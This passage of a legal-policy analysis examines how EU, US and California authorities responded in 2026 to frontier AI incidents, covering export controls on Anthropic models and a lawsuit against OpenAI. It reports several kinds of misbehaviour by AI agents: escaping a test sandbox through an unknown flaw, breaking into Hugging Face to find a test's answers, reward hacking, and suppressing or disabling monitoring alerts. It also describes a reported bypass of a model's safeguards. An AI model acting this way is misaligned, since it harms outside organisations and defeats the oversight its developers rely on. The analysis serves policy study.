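Virkkunen said on October 9 that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The lawyers Constantin cites are less sure, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the agents escaped.

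*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials look at the effects instead, and think the exemption no longer covers a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This reading suits the Act's purpose, since an attack does the same damage whether it starts in a test or in a finished product. But it fits the text less well, because the exemption depends on when the activity takes place and does not mention its consequences.

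The Commission has a stronger argument if the models were already on the market, because the exemption covers testing before release and should not protect further tests of a model that EU customers could already use. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in as Sol, the company's flagship. Faisal names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 among the Anthropic models, along with one that the company had not released. The Commission would still have to establish which of these models were on sale in the EU at the time.

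Another difficulty is that the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on August 2, 2026. The duties had applied since August 2025, but OpenAI could object to a fine for conduct that ended before the power took effect.

Both objections would be weaker against a non-monetary measure. The Commission could evaluate a model that is on sale now and, if the tests raised serious concern about its tendency to break out, ask the provider to reduce the risk. It would not have to prove that the July incidents broke the law, or even that the law covered them. An order to add safeguards may therefore be easier to defend in court than a fine in these cases, but the Commission would have to complete its first evaluation.

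### Is the AI Office too passive?

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament as its rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". 高 reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint seems inconsistent with OpenAI's notification, unless that came after the blog post. The AI Office also could not compel anyone to answer in July.

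Criticism of the Commission's conduct after August is harder to dismiss. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that he also thought the Commission's working methods unsuited to such fast-changing technology. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

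The AI Office has too few people for the work its critics want. Stan put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen, replying to a parliamentary question, said the whole office had more than 140 employees, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The 36 and the more than 40 may describe the same team, counted differently. If each of the 36 took charge of one company's answers from August, almost nobody would be left to test models.

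Because the AI Office is small, it has good reason to talk to developers before taking formal action. A developer that cooperates can explain its systems faster than outsiders can work them out, and may fix a fault without a lawsuit. The Commission argues that dialogue clarifies questions and helps providers improve their safety practices. But developers have little incentive to volunteer damaging facts. Even after two widely reported incidents, the AI Office considered the information that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient.

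Private talks also make the AI Office's record hard to judge. If a developer strengthened its test environments after a conversation with the office, the public might never hear of it, so the Commission may have achieved more than the public record shows.

Four months is short compared with similar cases. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission sent a formal request for information to the social media platform X in October 2023, opened proceedings that December, and imposed a fine in December 2025. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken roughly as long to get from request to proceedings. The lack of an order so far is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to issue one. The same pace would be far too slow for a model already causing serious harm, and the Commission has not yet used its emergency power.

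## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, seven weeks before the European Commission's powers took effect, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable models, offline in one evening. Export-control law exists mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign rivals.

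Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests, especially for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic received a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. The company now needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide" or release either model to any foreign person, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its older models running.

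Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after ordinary customers had been without it for about eighteen days.

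### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

The order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States, but the company could not tell which of its users were Americans. An internet address suggests a user's location, not their citizenship. Blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

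Business customers were almost as hard to screen, because an American company may employ foreigners. Anthropic would have had to check each person who used the company's account.

Anthropic also had no time to build nationality checks. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobeying it. The company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could therefore comply safely only by cutting everyone off. With a few weeks' notice, it might have asked users for identity documents and kept the models running for those who passed.

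Anthropic could apply for licences through the Commerce Department's online portal, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That procedure suits a company shipping machines to a known buyer, not one whose product had, by its own count, reached hundreds of millions of people.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Commerce changed this on June 26. Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that the new terms allowed access for foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. The department had apparently concluded that it could manage the danger by choosing which organisations had access,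 without restricting people by nationality.

### The legal theory

Commerce's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian technology with possible military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through regulations, which it usually changes by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. The bureau can act faster by sending a company an is-informed letter, which requires that company to get a licence for certain exports and takes effect without rulemaking.

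Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters usually concern specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

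The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. An American engineer may therefore need an export licence to show a Chinese colleague in California the source code for a controlled product.

The order fit section 744.22 poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the section concerns a defined set of countries, but the order also shut out citizens of every American ally. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could reply that a user in Germany might pass the model's answers to someone in China, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful software.

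The provision on emerging technology raised a procedural problem. The Act requires consultation among government departments and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. Commerce announced no such process before June 12.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The larger doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's code or weights.

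The Harvard Law Review argued that the bureau's past statements weaken its case. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to technology is necessarily a release. It has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and using a hosted model looks much like using any other cloud service.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also cited the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little need for it if the law already covered such use. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

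The government's position is strongest for the model weights. They are the technology itself, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Commerce could plausibly require a licence before a foreign employee handled them. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so this argument would support only a small part of the order.

To reach customers, Commerce could argue that the model's answers are technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled product, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build such software, its answer might count as an export. Rozenshtein considered this reading arguable. It would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute. And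 Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick's letter targeted the models, not particular answers.

Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. But the regulations already tolerate a similar risk with ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

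The argument about answers is probably the government's best, because it does not require a court to treat a conversation with a model as a transfer of the model. But it supports an order to block certain outputs much better than it supports a ban on all foreign users.

Other laws might not have served the government better. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, as in the sanctions on Russia, but the statute behind them protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

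### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, but David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, explained the order publicly. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, the company refused. Sacks called the danger grave because, he said, the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and said the government had imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. Lutnick later wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's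 Mythos* (2026). When he lifted the controls, he said the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. On June 30 it added that several less capable models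 had found the same flaws in its tests. It also said that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The two sides agree that someone got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much that mattered. Anthropic mentioned only in its second account that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said that every model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

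The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government published no tests of its own, but it may have had other evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

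Sacks's claim that Anthropic had a chance to act first is more plausible. Bove cites Politico reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Neither of Anthropic's two posts mentions such a request. If officials did ask, the company had some warning, but an informal request does not replace a written statement of the evidence.

Part of the disagreement was about what the government should control. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and restricting it because it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. The second standard has some merit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and officials may be too late by the time they can prove that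 a danger is new.

A government that took the second view should have restricted every model with the same capability, but Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans to do so. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure, but the case for singling out its models with a binding order remained weak.

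### A lawsuit and a letter from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and is a customer of Anthropic, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

Legion had been building Fable 5 into products that draft documents and manage cases. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* explains that Legion employed developers in Canada, so it would have had trouble even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans. Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a hosted model, that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

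The suit faced a serious obstacle because the Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge US agencies. Legion would have had to persuade the court that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was poorly reasoned.

Legion dropped the case in July after it regained access, so no court ruled on these questions. The government can use the same theory again without a precedent against it. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

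Four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, had written to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), contained twelve questions. The members asked which outside evaluators had taken part, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had first asked Anthropic for a voluntary fix. They also asked who could decide to restore access, and by what criteria.

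The members requested answers by June 26 but had no power to compel them. Commerce eased the order that day and lifted it four days later, which made the questions about restoring access less urgent. The questions about legal authority and evidence still mattered for the next developer to face such an order, but the published passages of Lutnick's later letters to Anthropic do not address them.

### The terms of the models' return

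Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic made more specific promises in its June 30 post. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards so they could test both before release. It would notify officials of significant safeguard bypasses, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and help draft a voluntary industry standard.

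Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer the government early access to their models. Anthropic said it had helped officials develop the approach and had worked with them on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Some of its promises therefore continued existing work. But Anthropic was negotiating from a weak position while its best models were offline, so it is hard to tell how far its other promises were voluntary.

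The outcome resembles compelled remediation, although Lutnick did not order any repairs in his June 12 letter. It also resembles the binding commitments that a provider can offer the European Commission, except that Lutnick could reimpose the ban with another letter.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of attempts. The filter's drawbacks mostly affected legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 now answered flagged requests instead of Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that some users also had basic biology questions blocked, though the filter described in Anthropic's post concerned cybersecurity.

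Anthropic also limited subscribers' access to Fable 5. It first said that they could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until July 7 and would then have to pay for it separately. It later extended their access until July 12. Neither Lutnick's reported terms nor Anthropic's post links these limits to the government, and they may have been an ordinary commercial decision.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

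The Commerce order was the US government's second serious non-monetary restriction on Anthropic in less than four months. The first grew out of a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its usage restrictions but would not let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

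Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

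After Anthropic refused, Trump told all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The possible losses from the designation were larger than many fines.

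The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before acting. It also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the first statute, which covers risks such as sabotage. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three challenged actions.

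On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

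The rulings differ on how far judges should trust the government about national security. The California court stressed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national-security system. The Washington majority worried about how the company might design the model. That concern is harder to disprove, and the majority left the Pentagon to weigh it.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work, but the California court has ruled that the wider boycott by contractors is unlawful. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

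Some observers suspected that the Commerce order was further retaliation against Anthropic. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by citing the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But the order came from a different department, followed a finding by one of Anthropic's own investors, and ended soon after the company added a safeguard. These facts are also consistent with officials acting only out of concern for security. The suspicion persists mainly because the government never explained why it treated Anthropic's models differently from others with similar abilities.

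The designation cases also suggest how a court might have treated the Commerce order. The California court faulted the Pentagon for skipping a hearing without showing that the matter was urgent, but Commerce could have argued that a flaw in a model already on general sale was urgent. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, calling the financial risk to one company "relatively contained". If judges took the same view of the Commerce order, Anthropic's models could have stayed offline for months even if it eventually won a lawsuit.

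### An order without a standard

The episode shows that a government can halt a leading model within hours, at least when the developer hosts the model and obeys the order. It is much weaker evidence about sanctions for noncompliance, because Commerce did not find that Anthropic had broken a rule, and no export control had applied to the two models before the letter arrived.

Other safety regulators also issue preventive orders, but they usually give the company a way to appeal or tell it what to fix. A company can appeal to a tribunal against a British prohibition notice, and regulators specified the corrections Boeing had to make before the 737 MAX could fly again. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", gave no factual basis for it and held no hearing. He explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic had to learn from negotiations what would satisfy the government.

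Other developers learned even less. They knew that a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards had led to a ban, but not how serious a bypass had to be to cause one. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model immune to every bypass. If that is right, even careful developers could receive such a letter at any time, so the threat of one gives them little guidance on what to improve.

The government already had some of the expertise it needed to set a standard. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models before release under agreements with the main developers. But the government has not published a rule that ties test results to restrictions. Such a rule could, for instance, require Commerce to suspend a model if a bypass lets amateurs carry out attacks that no other public model makes possible.

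On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, and for protections against political favouritism. Several bills now in Congress would create such powers.

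A fair process can be fast. Under a rule like the EU's for emergency orders, Lutnick could still have stopped both models on June 12, but he would have had to give his reasons and hear Anthropic's reply soon afterwards. A company that may face such orders has an interest in slowing them down, and a full hearing before every order would be dangerous if attackers were already using the model.

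## California's suit for an injunction against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Four months later, California asked a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI doesn't have to do anything unless California wins in court, whereas the Commerce Department was able to take two models offline with only a letter.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the incident. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an environment with no route to the internet except a service that fetched software packages. They got online through a previously unknown flaw in that service and broke into Hugging Face, which they reasoned might hold the answers to their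 test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

In August a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that its products posed an imminent risk of substantial harm, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Alabama opened an investigation the same month. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just promised to slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30, and sued on November 16.

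### The complaint

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarises Bonta's two claims. The first is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct, such as polluting a river, that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of many people. The second is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta says the company falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight.

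Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. California Attorney General Bonta writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI's technical report supports part of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their tools failed, and sometimes received rewards for doing so.

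The complaint asks for abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The penalties and the profits are monetary, and the profits may be hard to calculate because OpenAI does not sell its tests. The state might argue that lax testing let the company release models sooner, or that customers paid for models because they trusted its safety claims, but neither argument gives an obvious figure.

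OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Bonta disputes how open the company has been, and the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

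Bonta defended the suit in a newsletter the following weekend, as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. By early December there were no public reports of a hearing or motion. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not yet due.

### What the state must prove

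A judge can grant a preliminary injunction to prevent harm before trial. California courts consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. If the state sues under a statute that expressly allows injunctions, as the Unfair Competition Law does, and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the judge presumes that the public would suffer more than the company. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs that harm against the harm to the public.

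Uber and Lyft lost under this test in 2020. California sued them in May for treating drivers as contractors, and in August a judge of the same San Francisco court ordered them to stop. Both companies threatened to shut down in the state. An appeals court paused the order and then upheld it in October, but voters exempted the companies from the law in November, before the order took effect. The case suggests that California could get a preliminary order against OpenAI within months. But the judge in the Uber case applied a detailed employment statute, and no comparable statute specifies how to test an AI model.

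To win a permanent injunction, the state must prove its claims at trial and show that the violations will probably recur. OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the problem, but if every major lab struggles to control its agents, as OpenAI said in its reply to the suit, another escape is more likely. The state can also cite OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's reply does help it against the charge that it was unusually careless.

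The deception claim looks easier to prove. The state has to show that the public was likely to be misled, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. The remedy might be narrow, though, since OpenAI could obey an order against misleading statements by promising less, without changing any of its tests.

The nuisance claim could apply to the testing itself, but it is harder to prove because a nuisance must affect the public and Hugging Face is one company. Bonta responds that any product that relies on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk next time. Judges have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. California courts made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. The state could also try to challenge the tests under the Unfair Competition Law by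 arguing that they were unfair to the businesses they endangered.

### Wording an order about safe testing

An order to test models "safely" would leave OpenAI even more room for dispute than the app-store injunction left Apple.

A judge could base more precise terms on the July incident. The order could forbid OpenAI to run hacking tests, with the safety filters off, on any machine that has a path to the internet. It could require a person to review alerts around the clock and be able to stop every agent at once. It could also require OpenAI to tell the Attorney General about any escape within 72 hours.

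Rules about equipment can fail to cover the next fault. OpenAI believed its sandbox was closed, but the models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The judge could avoid this weakness with a rule about results, such as an order that no OpenAI agent may enter another organisation's computers without permission. That order would be clear, but OpenAI might be unable to guarantee compliance except by stopping the tests, and a California court cannot hold someone in contempt for failing to do the impossible. It might be better to bar any hacking test until outside specialists have tried and failed to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI could comply with that whatever its models did, although the specialists might miss a flaw that a model would find.

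The injunction's wording also affects whether it stays in force while OpenAI appeals. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that compels a company to do something new, but not one that only forbids an activity. An order to build a monitoring system could therefore go unenforced for years, while a ban on running certain tests would normally stay in force. The state could not gain much by rewriting every duty as a prohibition, because judges look at an order's effect as well as its wording.

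### Monitoring and contempt

The plaintiff normally watches for violations of an injunction and brings them to the judge, who can also appoint an outside monitor at the company's expense. Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. These hires would still depend on OpenAI for records of tests run entirely inside the company. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim, but an escape that harmed nobody might leave no trace outside OpenAI. The state says it got little from its subpoenas, so the order would need to guarantee access to logs and staff.

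If OpenAI disobeyed an injunction, the state could ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. Because California treats contempt much like a crime, the state would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that OpenAI knew of the order, could have obeyed it and willfully did not.

The financial penalties for violating an injunction are small. A court can impose up to $1,000 for each act of contempt. The Unfair Competition Law also allows up to $6,000 for each intentional violation, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. At the maximum rate, intentionally violating one term of an injunction for a year would cost about $2.2 million under that law. The daily penalty in the Amsterdam order over Grok is many times higher.

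OpenAI would also face stronger threats than $6,000 a day. A judge can jail someone for up to five days for an act of contempt or, if the person refuses to do something within their power, until they do it. Jail may matter to executives who would not be moved by the money. The judge can also tighten the order, for example by replacing conditions on a test with a ban. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, so it would have to explain a contempt finding to investors.

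### Why such suits usually end in a settlement

Most consumer-protection suits by American states against large companies end in a consent judgment. The two sides negotiate the terms, usually without the company admitting fault, and the judge makes them a binding order. Violating that order is contempt of court, as it would be for an order issued after a trial. This makes a consent judgment easier to enforce than the binding commitments in the EU's AI Act.

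OpenAI would have good reasons to settle. A trial could expose internal records of some 80 incidents, which private plaintiffs could use in their own suits. The company also knows its testing systems far better than a judge does, so it could propose terms it can carry out.

A settlement would get the state safeguards sooner and avoid the risk of losing a novel nuisance claim. It could also include terms that a judge might hesitate to impose. In August 2026, a coalition of attorneys general settled with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to children. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, set default daily time limits for children, and accept an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General. The US Federal Trade Commission has used negotiated orders similarly.

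The parties to a settlement bargain in private, and no court decides whether the old laws cover the testing of AI models. Other developers would learn what OpenAI had agreed to, but not whether the law required them to do the same. A state short of technical staff may also accept promises that sound stricter than they are. Pusateri said that OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office, which leaves the company room to negotiate.

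### The laws written for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers such as OpenAI to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2026), each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier draft of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

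SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for injunctions. Whistleblowers can get an injunction against retaliation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), but that would not change how a company tests its models. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General seek injunctions.

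New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The state's attorney general can then seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that these limits were originally $10 million and $30 million.

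New York's position on injunctions is less certain. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) said in January that only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and that courts could also grant injunctive or declaratory relief. The final amendment later moved the Act closer to SB 53 and may have removed the clause on injunctive relief. Its removal may not matter much, because a general New York statute already lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law.

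### Why California used older laws

Bonta said in September that California was holding frontier labs accountable under both SB 53 and its consumer-protection laws. But the caption of the November complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the press release names no other law as the basis of the suit.

SB 53 is a poor fit for the July incident. KQED explains that developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Another provision may still apply. It covers models that use deception to get past their developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception or escape. But the state would also have to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.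 That would be hard to show for a break-in at Hugging Face to cheat on a test, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

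The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Both allow a judge to order changes in OpenAI's conduct. The Unfair Competition Law limits penalties to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated largely by counting its misleading marketing materials for pelvic implants this way. A deception claim under SB 53 would also be weaker because the law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

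California could still invoke SB 53 in the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The Institute for Law & AI expects the state to enforce a separate AI law, on training-data disclosure, this way because that law has no enforcement clause. SB 53 has one, but remedies under the Unfair Competition Law are generally available in addition to those in other statutes. The state could therefore argue that a breach of SB 53 justifies an injunction even though SB 53 does not mention one. Bonta already alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the alleged conduct would also breach SB 53.

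### Is a court the right place for this?

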